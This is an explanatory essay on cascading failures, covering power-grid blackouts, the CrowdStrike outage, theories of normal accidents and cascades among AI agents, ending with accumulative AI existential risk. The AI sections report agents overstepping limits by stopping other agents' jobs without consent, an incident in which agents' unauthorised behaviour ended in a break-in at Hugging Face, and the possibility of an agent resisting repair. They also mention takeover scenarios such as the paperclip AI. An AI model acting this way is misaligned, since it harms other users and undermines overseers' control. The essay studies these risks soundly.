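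Blackout records have a heavy tail, which means that the probability of a blackout falls so slowly with its size that enormous ones are rare but should be expected. If power lines failed independently of one another, that probability would fall exponentially, and very large blackouts would practically never happen. Weather set off about half of the 427 blackouts in the records. When Carreras and colleagues removed those, the distribution kept the same shape, so weather alone doesn't explain the heavy tail.

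With a longer record, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, put numbers on this for the western North American grid. At the rates in the data, 200 years would bring about 1,000 reportable blackouts. Of these, 243 would exceed 1,000 megawatts (roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor), 45 would exceed 5,000 and 18 would exceed 10,000. The probability that a blackout exceeds size x is roughly proportional to

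x^(−α), with α close to 1,

so a blackout ten times as large is about ten times as rare.

The risk from large blackouts depends on how their cost grows with size, as well as on how often they happen. Larger blackouts also last longer, and Carreras and colleagues estimate that the direct cost grows roughly as size to the power 1.5. Blackouts between 1,000 and 10,000 megawatts are about a tenth as common as those between 100 and 1,000, but each costs about 32 times as much as one a tenth its size. The larger group therefore costs about three times as much in total, and the next tenfold range would cost about three times as much as that.

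When applied to the actual records, the method gives a total risk of 700, in arbitrary units, for blackouts above 1,000 megawatts and 60 for those between 100 and 1,000. If cost grows only in proportion to size, the figures are 8 and 3. The larger blackouts therefore carry most of the risk under either assumption, although they make up only about a quarter of the blackouts above 100 megawatts.

Averages are misleading in such a system, usually because they are too low. Carreras and colleagues estimate the true mean size of a western blackout at about 1,500 megawatts, but in two years out of three, the mean for that year would be below 1,000 because no giant blackout occurred. Even a ten-year average would be within 500 megawatts of the true mean only slightly more than half the time. Many organisations make the problem worse by leaving out the largest events when they calculate reliability.

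Some records have an even heavier tail. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025) reports an α of 0.75 for the cost of one utility's outages. When α is below 1, a power law without an upper limit has no finite mean, so the average cost in the records tends to keep rising as more outages are added.

This is why van Eeten's finding and the heavy tail can both be true. In the branching model, too, most cascades stop quickly but a few grow very large when the ratio is just below 1. Even after a thousand cascades that stopped quickly, a disastrous one could happen next year.

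### How far does the tail go?

Researchers disagree about what causes the heavy tail. In 2004, Carreras and colleagues suggested self-organised criticality, in which a system drifts towards a state where disturbances of every size can occur. Growing demand uses up a grid's spare capacity until a blackout prompts the operators to add more, and then demand grows again. If they are right, the grid keeps returning to the point where large cascades are possible, however much anyone spends on it.

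*Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* confirms the heavy tail but disputes this explanation, because the times between blackouts didn't follow the pattern its authors expected of such a system. Carreras, Newman and Dobson replied that these times depend on what triggers blackouts, such as lightning, and are not evidence about the state of the grid. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) offers a simpler explanation. City sizes also have a heavy tail, with almost the same exponent in the American data, and a failure that cuts off a larger city causes a larger blackout. On this account, blackout sizes could have a heavy tail even if the grid were nowhere near a critical point.

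The power-law pattern is less clear outside North America. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) lists studies that found power-law tails in New Zealand, China and Norway. But in the European records behind *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009), the power law covered only 15% of events when measured by undelivered energy, and less than 10% when measured by lost power. This doesn't refute the pattern, since a tail always contains a minority of events, but it means the exponents are estimated from fairly few blackouts.

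Nobody knows how likely the very largest blackouts are. The largest western blackout in the data was about 30,000 megawatts, and losing the entire western grid would mean about 150,000. When Carreras, Newman and Dobson added one imaginary blackout of that size to 22 years of records, their estimate for large blackouts rose from 700 to 3,300. They don't know whether such an event is very rare or close to impossible, since in some cascade models the probability drops steeply for the largest blackouts. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) extends the trend beyond the largest recorded outage, on the grounds that the worst possible one has probably not happened yet. That seems the more sensible default, at least up to the size of the grid. The data give no reason to extend the trend further, to a failure of many grids at once, because the physical process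 that produced them stops at the grid's edge.

### Italy, September 2003

The blackout that inspired the interdependent-network model struck Italy on 28 September 2003, when the country was importing about a quarter of its electricity. At 3:01 a.m. a heavily loaded Swiss line sagged into a tree and disconnected, and its load moved to the neighbouring lines. Operators tried and failed to reconnect the line. At 3:11 the Swiss coordinators telephoned their Italian colleagues and asked them to cut imports by 300 megawatts. The Italians did so within ten minutes, but the cut was too small. At 3:25 a second overloaded Swiss line touched a tree, and within seconds the remaining connections between Italy and its neighbours disconnected.

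Italy then had far more demand than supply. Automatic systems cut off customers to close the gap, but many power stations tripped early. About two and a half minutes after the separation, the whole mainland and Sicily had no power. The blackout affected 56 million people. Power returned to the north during the morning and to the last parts of Sicily at about 9:40 p.m.

The network papers give a different account, in which power stations shut down and disabled internet nodes, and the resulting loss of control data made more power stations shut down. The official investigation by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid operators, attributed the collapse to overloaded lines, the slow response to the first failure, and generators that disconnected too soon, none of which requires feedback from the internet. Two and a half minutes is also very little time for that feedback to take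 effect, since control equipment normally has batteries.

The blackout is much better evidence for the load-redistribution model than for the model it inspired, although communications did lose power that night and this quite possibly slowed the restart. The blackout also began slowly and then sped up. For 24 minutes after the first line failed, people had time to prevent the collapse by cutting imports much further, but once the second line failed, they had neither the time nor a remedy that would have worked.

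### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

In the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, operators had less than 24 minutes to respond. The account below mostly follows the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from the official investigation organised by ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission system operators.

The cascade spread through high voltage instead of overload. Part of the power in an alternating-current grid, called reactive power, flows back and forth without delivering energy. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Many generators absorb it, as do devices called shunt reactors, and this lowers the voltage. Generators disconnect automatically if the voltage gets too high, to prevent damage. A generator that disconnects stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and the next generator may disconnect as well.

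Shortly after noon, power oscillated across the grid twice, at 12:03 and 12:19 according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. Operators calmed the oscillations by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines in southern Spain. This worked, but the lines now carried less power, so the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors during the oscillations, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use, and someone had to switch on the rest by hand.

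At 12:32:57, generators in Granada producing 355 megawatts disconnected. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts across five provinces one second later. By 12:33:21, all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the complete blackout at 12:33:29. That morning, the grid had passed the standard test of whether it could survive the loss of any single component.

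Both countries had automatic defence plans, which cut off customers as designed. These plans address a shortage of generation, for which cutting demand is the right response, as it would have been for the three lines to the town in the load model. But cutting demand couldn't help against high voltage, and may even have made things worse because it leaves lines more lightly loaded. ENTSO-E's panel concluded only that the plans could not stop the blackout because it was an overvoltage event.

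The panel found no single root cause. Spain allowed its grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators disconnected. Some generators' protective settings did not match the requirements. Wind and solar plants ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have. The event was a cascade because each disconnection made the next more likely. It also had a common-cause element, since the generators shared a weakness that partly explains why so many disconnected so quickly.

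Roughly 60 million people lost power, according to an early analysis from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU, 2025). ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* records only a brief disruption outside the peninsula, in a small part of south-west France. According to Power Peak Digest, Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m., a little under 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at 4 a.m., about 15 and a half hours after it.

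### The CrowdStrike update, July 2024

CrowdStrike says it released its faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. The withdrawal didn't fix computers that had already crashed, and technicians often had to restart them one at a time and delete the faulty file by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of the Windows machines running its software were back online by 25 July.

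No computer passed the fault to another, so the propagation ratio among them was zero and the crashes were purely a common-cause failure. The only cascade came afterwards, in the services that depended on the computers, and it was shallow and went in only one direction.

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Its disruption continued long after most competitors had recovered because the software that matches crews to aircraft could not catch up with the backlog of changes. Each cancelled flight left a crew in the wrong city for its next flight.

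Klaver and Luiijf's *Analyzing the Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructures* lists widespread use of the same vulnerable software as a source of common-cause failure, alongside floods and wildfires. The definition it quotes requires the failures to occur in the same place or area, which fits floods but not software, whose users may be anywhere. A shared software flaw is more worrying than most cascades because it can start failures on every continent within an hour, without having to spread from one victim to the next.

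### Are such accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. By complex, he meant that parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people have time to sort out surprises. Failures at a dam happen fast because it is tightly coupled, but people can at least foresee them because it is not complex. When a system has both properties, Perrow thought, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident. He called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built.

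His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was minor, and the operators' reaction made sense given what they could see.

Perrow also doubted that better management could solve the problem. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central procedures because there is no time for discussion. An organisation can't easily have both. Adding safety devices may not help either, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

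Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that run dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. They spent time on American aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a nuclear power station, and found that these high-reliability organisations could manage both. In quiet periods, people followed rank and procedure. When the pace picked up, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor could halt a landing if they saw a hazard. The organisations also trained constantly, kept spare staff and equipment, and learned from near misses.

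Engineers have applied both theories to power grids. A 2018 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine calls air traffic control "a darling of both frameworks" and discusses an earlier proposal that electricity companies should learn from it, for example by keeping investigations of failures separate from operations. The comparison is imperfect, because overwhelmed controllers can loosen the coupling by holding aircraft on the ground, while a grid has to balance supply and demand every second.

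The Iberian blackout fits Perrow's description well. The operators fixed one problem (oscillations) with measures that raised the voltage, and the last line of defence was built for a different kind of failure. But the expert panel judged that all of its remedies were already technically feasible, and several of the causes, such as wrong protective settings, were ordinary defects that someone could have found. Both theories can explain nearly any accident after the fact, so it is hard to test one against the other. Perrow never gave a rate, so "sooner or later" could mean ten years or a thousand. The Berkeley researchers picked organisations with good records, and some of those records may be partly luck. The methods they describe also depend on practice, and it is hard to practise for a failure that has never happened before.

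A reasonable conclusion is that good organisation makes accidents much rarer but probably never eliminates them. That is good enough for systems that can recover from their worst accident.

### When the second disaster is worse than the first

Most of the events so far hurt people mainly by interrupting services. In *A definition of cascading disasters and cascading effects* (2015), Pescaroli and Alexander reserve the term "cascading disaster" for something more serious, in which an initial event leads to secondary emergencies that add to the harm and can become larger than the initial event. The path of such a disaster branches, and some branches amplify the damage, so they object to the usual picture of toppling dominoes, where each piece knocks over one other piece of the same size. The amount of amplification depends on existing weaknesses, particularly in critical infrastructure.

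The standard example is Fukushima. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the nuclear plant off from the grid, and its diesel generators started as planned. The tsunami caused by the same earthquake then flooded most of them, so the backup failed from the same cause as the main supply. The reactors lost cooling, and three of them melted down. A commission of the Japanese parliament called the accident "manmade" because the company and its regulators had known about the tsunami risk and put off acting on it. This diagnosis is less fatalistic than Perrow's, since the combination of failures was foreseeable and some people had foreseen it.

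About 50 of the deaths from Hurricane Sandy in the United States in 2012 were linked to long power cuts and the cold weather that followed the storm. For those people, how long the outage lasted mattered more than how far it spread, and the length of an outage depends on how quickly help arrives.

### What ended each event

In the blackouts in Italy and in Spain and Portugal, nobody inside the blackout area stopped the cascade, which ended when everything there was already off. The rest of Europe was spared because the connecting lines disconnected, which heise online reports happened automatically and fast in the Iberian case. CrowdStrike's failure ended because the company could withdraw the file and most of the world's computers did not run its software.

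Recovery then relied heavily on systems that still worked. A dead grid is hard to restart because most power stations need electricity to start. FAU lists the connections to France and Morocco, gas plants and hydroelectric plants as crucial to the Iberian restart. After CrowdStrike's update, technicians could look up the repair instructions on working phones and websites, and buy what they needed from shops whose tills had not crashed.

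An electrical cascade could hardly become global by itself, because the continents do not share one grid. A worldwide blackout would need a common cause, such as an extreme solar storm or a flaw in control software that every grid uses. Outside help like the power France supplied might then be unavailable. Operators can still start the few stations that need no outside power, build a small working grid, or island, around each, and then join the islands. Power Peak Digest reports that such islands helped to restore power in Portugal, although the first attempts failed. heise online mentions units that did not start and operators who had trouble reaching one another.

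So an unaided restart is probably possible in most countries with hydroelectric or suitable gas plants, but it would be slower. Backup generators at hospitals and telephone exchanges usually run out of fuel within days, and the crews who restart the grid need those telephones. A country hit by an ordinary disaster can borrow generators, spare transformers and specialists from its neighbours, but in a global disaster the neighbours would need the same transformers. Every event described here left a large undamaged area outside it, so recovery times of 12 hours or a week are weak evidence about recovery without one, and even weaker evidence about whether a society could rebuild after a collapse that lasted for years.

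## Cascading failures involving AI systems

Failures can spread between AI systems through overload or loss of supply, but also when one system uses another's wrong answer. The system that gave the wrong answer can appear to be working normally, whereas the operators of a power line can usually see when it has stopped carrying electricity.

A large cascade among AI systems would still need all four conditions: real dependence, a propagation ratio near or above 1, tight coupling and no intact reserve. These conditions could occur together in several ways. One model's error can pass into another model's input, and then a third's. Many services can lose the same model or cloud provider at once. AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by running code, sending messages and using other software) can react to one another faster than people can intervene. Researchers have run good experiments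 on how errors pass between models and on groups of agents, mostly with small simulated tasks. There is much less evidence about shared providers and financial markets.

### Errors that pass from one model to the next

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the first agent in a team one false statement, a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved, and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six widely used frameworks for running agent teams that they tested, every agent had adopted the error by the end, even in some teams with an agent whose job was to review the others' work.

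Their model of the process is close to the branching model. While the error is still rare, its propagation ratio is

r = βρ(A)/δ.

Here β is the chance per round that an agent adopts the error from another agent whose output it reads, and δ is the chance per round that it drops the error. ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of which agents read which. The numerator is the rate at which the error spreads to new agents, and 1/δ is the average number of rounds an agent keeps it.

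When five agents all read one another's messages, ρ(A) is 4. For teams in which everyone talks to everyone, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. These values give an r of about 59, which in a team of five just means that everyone adopts the error very quickly. Even if every agent dropped the error after one round, r would still be about 1.5, so stopping the spread would require agents to adopt errors less readily. A filter that checked each claim before passing it on did roughly this, and kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

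In a one-way chain, where no agent reads anything from further down the line, ρ(A) is zero. An error can still reach every agent, but it stops at the last one. How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two frameworks where a central agent coordinated the rest, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached only 10% or 16% of agents, depending on the framework.

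An error planted in an agent's instructions probably spreads more easily than an ordinary mistake, because agents are supposed to follow their instructions. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studied naturally occurring mistakes and found that they tended to shrink as answers passed from one model to the next. The study ran 500 chains in which GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B answered questions from ten subjects, with each model seeing the question and all the earlier answers. In chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last. Accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, possibly because later models removed some true statements along with the false ones.

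The two results are consistent if a model corrects an error only when it has information that casts doubt on the claim. A model can use general knowledge to detect the wrong date for a famous battle, but not to determine whether a company has moved its data.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, and also found that checking by a coordinator helped. Teams that pooled their agents' results unchecked amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while teams with a coordinator that checked the results first amplified them by a factor of 4.4. The agents in the unchecked teams worked separately, so the higher figure reflects the lack of checking more than the spread of errors between agents.

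### Different models often make the same mistakes

A second model is a useful check only if it doesn't share the first one's error. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

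Kohli translates the overlap into an effective number of independent votes,

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.39, nine models are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The correct answer in this test was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, and people disagreed about some of the questions. But the difficulty of the questions explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall.

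In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, which have less disputable answers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from how strongly the models' errors correlate in general. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Still, someone who compares models two at a time will probably underestimate how often they all fail together.

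Models that fail on the same question often give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. More accurate models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), whose largest dataset covered 349 models, found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. They make fewer mistakes, but a second model checking their work may miss a larger share of those that remain.

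An obvious remedy is to use a checker from a different developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models that judged whether claims were true. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and c is the correlation between their errors, both accept it with probability

p₁p₂ + c√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

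If one AI model checks another and each wrongly accepts 10% of false claims, both would accept 1% of false claims if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families, which would raise that share to 4.2% and 3.3%, respectively. In their data, the benefit of pairing different families was even less clear. Doing so reduced shared acceptance of false claims from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, but increased it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A more accurate checker seems to help more than one that is only from a different family.

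These shared mistakes are not cascades, since no model's error causes another's. But they can keep a cascade going, because a model that checks another's output will pass on any error the two share.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A model that would catch a problem when working alone may miss it when working in a team of its copies. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs a single agent built the program, and in others a manager and eight coders, all copies of the same model, built it together. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and by how much.

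With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and between 12 and 17 for the other models. A good result from a single agent is therefore weak evidence that a team will do well, and so is a team's good result on a different task.

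Transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest this happened because agents in teams tested the whole program less often, so they discovered fewer harmful results, and were less likely to fix the ones they found. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Differences in testing, discovery and repair statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but a much smaller share in the news task.

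Peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for the whole system and for one coder to be responsible for the system's safety, with permission to change any file.

The experiment covered only Claude models and did not measure a cascade. A team that missed more sepsis cases also spent less money, so the gap partly reflects different priorities. Still, the results suggest that a team of nine agents can let a cascade continue even when any of them could stop it.

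### Many services on one provider

When many services use the same model, they can fail at the same time even if no failure spreads between them. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested that authorities track how critical and how concentrated AI suppliers are, and how easily firms could replace them.

This dependence is mostly one-way, so an outage would directly cause many failures, but those would probably cause few others, much as happened with the CrowdStrike update in 2024.

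An outage could spread further if customers all switched to the same alternatives. Suppose three providers share the market equally and one fails. If its customers split evenly between the other two, each has to handle 50% more requests. Unlike a power line, which can't refuse current, a provider can refuse requests it has no capacity for, so the likely result is slow or patchy service instead of total failure. Nobody has confirmed that this kind of overload happened in the September 2026 outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

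A flawed model could be worse than an unavailable one. If a provider releases an update with a subtle fault, its customers' services keep running but give wrong answers. No backup takes over because the services haven't stopped. Even if customers switched to a rival's model, the studies of shared errors suggest that it might have the same fault.

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. According to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), the government and the companies had no evidence of a link or a cyberattack, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. On that evidence, the outages were neither a cascade nor a common-cause failure. AI may have contributed indirectly,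 because organisations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, and rushed patches can break systems. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the National Security Agency's outage. If it also caused several of the others, those outages would share a common cause, but officials have linked it only to the agency's.

The other event began with two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before websites were patched. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according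 to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the release, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

The PHP flaws could have led to a common-cause failure on an enormous scale. Most of the known disruption came from precautions, however, and there is no sign that one site's failure caused another's. AI helped researchers find the flaws, and fear that attackers would also use AI left site owners less time to install the fixes calmly.

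### Agents that react to one another

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two simulated servers. Server A could complete six jobs per round and server B two. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round, all 16 first chose A. The ten that A rejected all switched to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. The agents finished sooner when they couldn't see the request counts.

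In another test, server A had recovered from a failure, but the official status report was out of date and still listed it as down. Nine agents had jobs left. When Claude Haiku 5.5 agents saw a record of one successful request to A, all nine chose A, so only six jobs succeeded and server B went unused. If seven had chosen A and two had chosen B, eight would have succeeded. Sharing the record still helped overall, cutting missed deadlines from about 30% to 19%. With two other models, the researchers spread the agents out by giving each one a different number, without telling them how to use it. The agents completed more jobs than when all members of a group received the same number.

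The agents crowded together because they responded in the same way to the same information. At first, this is closer to a common-cause failure than a cascade. It becomes a cascade when one agent's action changes what the others see and triggers their next move. In a financial market, for example, one sale can lower the price and prompt more sales.

Financial regulators call this herding. In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that future AI trading strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* judged that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks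 to financial system* (2026) reported that the Bank told lawmakers in April that it was running simulations and scenario analysis, focusing on herding that could worsen sell-offs.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, returned to the subject in her June speech *Agents of change* (2026). According to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, she said that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could make markets more volatile under stress, and that relying on "a human in the loop for all agent actions" was unlikely to be realistic. These warnings are about what could happen, and none identifies a market fall caused by AI herding.

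*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes further mechanisms in a scenario where parts of an electricity grid trade power through AI agents. They include herding, tacit collusion over prices, and chaotic markets in which different kinds of agents interact. If the last of these is realistic, replacing identical agents with varied ones would not always make a market calmer. The study's scenarios are exploratory and it includes no measurements, so it can help researchers decide what to test but not estimate how likely these outcomes are.

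*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured what happens when AI agents serving different people share a scarce resource. Using five models and 77 scenarios, it compared teams in which each user had a separate agent against a single coordinator that served everyone. In one set of scenarios, researchers' agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams achieved 30% of the best possible result and the coordinator achieved 64%. Larger teams were also more passive. The share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

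In a simulated clinic where facts about each urgent patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded with 70% of the patients and the coordinator with 85%. In 80% of the cases that the teams missed, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end, so lack of information was not always the problem. Better instructions raised the teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

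In other scenarios, agents moved too quickly. Several people's agents arranged a shared meal or booking, and one person had a special request. In at least 94% of completed team runs, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but it was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. This is tight coupling on a small scale, since the agent committed everyone before a correction could reach it. Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed Opus 5 cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The request survived in 73% of these runs, compared with 46% when they reran the cases unchanged. An automatic pause can therefore partly substitute for a person in the loop.

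In July 2026, unauthorised behaviour spread among hundreds of OpenAI agents during a security evaluation and ended in a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. Paliskara and colleagues count this incident among the serious harms that groups of agents have already caused.

### How AI differs from a power line

Copies of an AI model are identical, so an input that causes one to fail is likely to affect every copy that receives it. Power transformers of the same design, by contrast, age differently and rarely fail at the same time. Using identical copies mostly increases the number of initial failures rather than the propagation ratio, but in the threshold models, enough initial failures could start a global cascade that a single failure could not. Identical copies do raise the ratio when they read or check one another's work, because they tend to accept the same errors. They are also easier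 to repair, since a provider that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once, whereas technicians had to visit many of the computers that crashed in 2024.

AI agents also differ from power lines in that they pursue goals. An agent that meets an obstacle may look for another way to finish its task, and so carry a failure past a barrier that would otherwise have stopped it. In the shared-budget scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. The runs with this interference usually scored higher, so an operator who looked only at total output might well encourage it. Such behaviour can raise the propagation ratio and endanger any reserve the agents can reach and use.

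An agent could even resist repair, for example by undoing a change that interferes with its task, though none of the experiments above tested this. Even without resistance, errors can become harder to remove as more work relies on them. When Xie and colleagues corrected a planted error at the second step, the team of agents had produced one round of work that relied on it. By the sixth step, the team had produced almost four such rounds.

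Other differences lower the ratio. AI can find flaws before they cause failures, as it did with PHP, and later models in a chain can remove an earlier one's mistakes. An automated operator could also act during a cascade that is too fast for people to respond to, like the one in Spain and Portugal. But acting quickly helps only if the diagnosis is right. The automatic defences in Spain and Portugal were also fast, but they were designed for a different problem.

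Agents' behaviour is also much easier to change than a grid. Giving each agent different numbers, adding a rule about unread messages and giving a coder authority over safety all improved results without anyone having to build anything. But each change requires someone who can set rules for the whole group, and there may be no such person when agents belong to different companies and meet in a market.

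None of these studies measured a propagation ratio for AI systems in ordinary use, so AI's net effect on cascades is uncertain. It probably depends on whether the AI that does the repairs shares the fault. A repair system without the fault should stop many failures early, but one that shares it may fail along with everything else or make things worse. AI could therefore make small cascades rarer without making the largest ones less likely, so a record of quick repairs would be little evidence about the risk of large ones.

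## Can many lesser AI harms add up to an existential catastrophe?

Most of the harms attributed to AI today are far too small to threaten humanity. A scammer uses a cloned voice to persuade a pensioner to empty her savings account, or a firm replaces its translators with a chatbot. Arguments about existential catastrophe usually start with one very capable AI system that escapes human control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, asks whether the smaller harms could also cause such a catastrophe by gradually weakening society.

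### Decisive and accumulative risk

In the usual picture of AI existential catastrophe, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive, a single cause affects everything and no resistance is strong enough to stop it. Her example is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI takes over the world's resources to make them and eliminates people because they might switch it off.

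In the accumulative picture, many AI systems each do limited damage to some part of society. Institutions recover from some of it but become less resilient over the years, until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". The event can be modest. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

Kasirzadeh divides the process into four stages. It begins with a perturbation, such as a software bug in one AI model. The effects then propagate to whatever depends on that model. Other systems amplify them by building on the faulty output or feeding it back to its source. Finally, the whole system reaches a threshold where one more small disturbance abruptly shifts it to a different state. The first three stages would also describe an ordinary cascade, but she applies them to the economy, politics and the armed forces as well as to software.

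The pairs of networks that Buldyrev and colleagues studied collapse abruptly at a threshold like this, but only when enough nodes depend on a partner in the other network. Nobody knows whether a whole society resembles that case, and Kasirzadeh leaves finding the thresholds to later research.

Her main illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and American and Chinese blocs have split the global economy between them. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, governments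 are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario shows why the order of events matters. A society with trusted news, money in reserve and cooperative neighbours might get through the same blackouts in a few weeks. The scenario also brings together harms that specialists usually study separately, such as job losses, surveillance and insecure household devices.

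The story can't show that any of this is likely, because Kasirzadeh assumes every link in it. A story with ten links, each 70% likely given the ones before it, has about a 3% chance of coming true as told, though other sequences of events could lead to the same outcome. The trigger, a simultaneous attack on power grids on three continents, would be a grave disaster for any society, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier harms contributed. Kasirzadeh also ends the story with wars and broken institutions, without explaining why the survivors could not rebuild.

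### The polycrisis argument

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, puts a related argument in a form that is easier to test. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. His argument has three premises:

1. AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
2. These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The total will cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

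Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, assumes that no single actor dominates the world in the coming decades, that change is slow enough for people to engage with it, and that AI agents don't pursue their goals without limit. These assumptions exclude the paperclip story, so his argument should interest people who find a sudden AI takeover hard to believe. His list of harms includes cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power.

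Bales supports the second premise mainly by arguing that some harms weaken society's capacity to respond to the others. He describes four ways this could happen.

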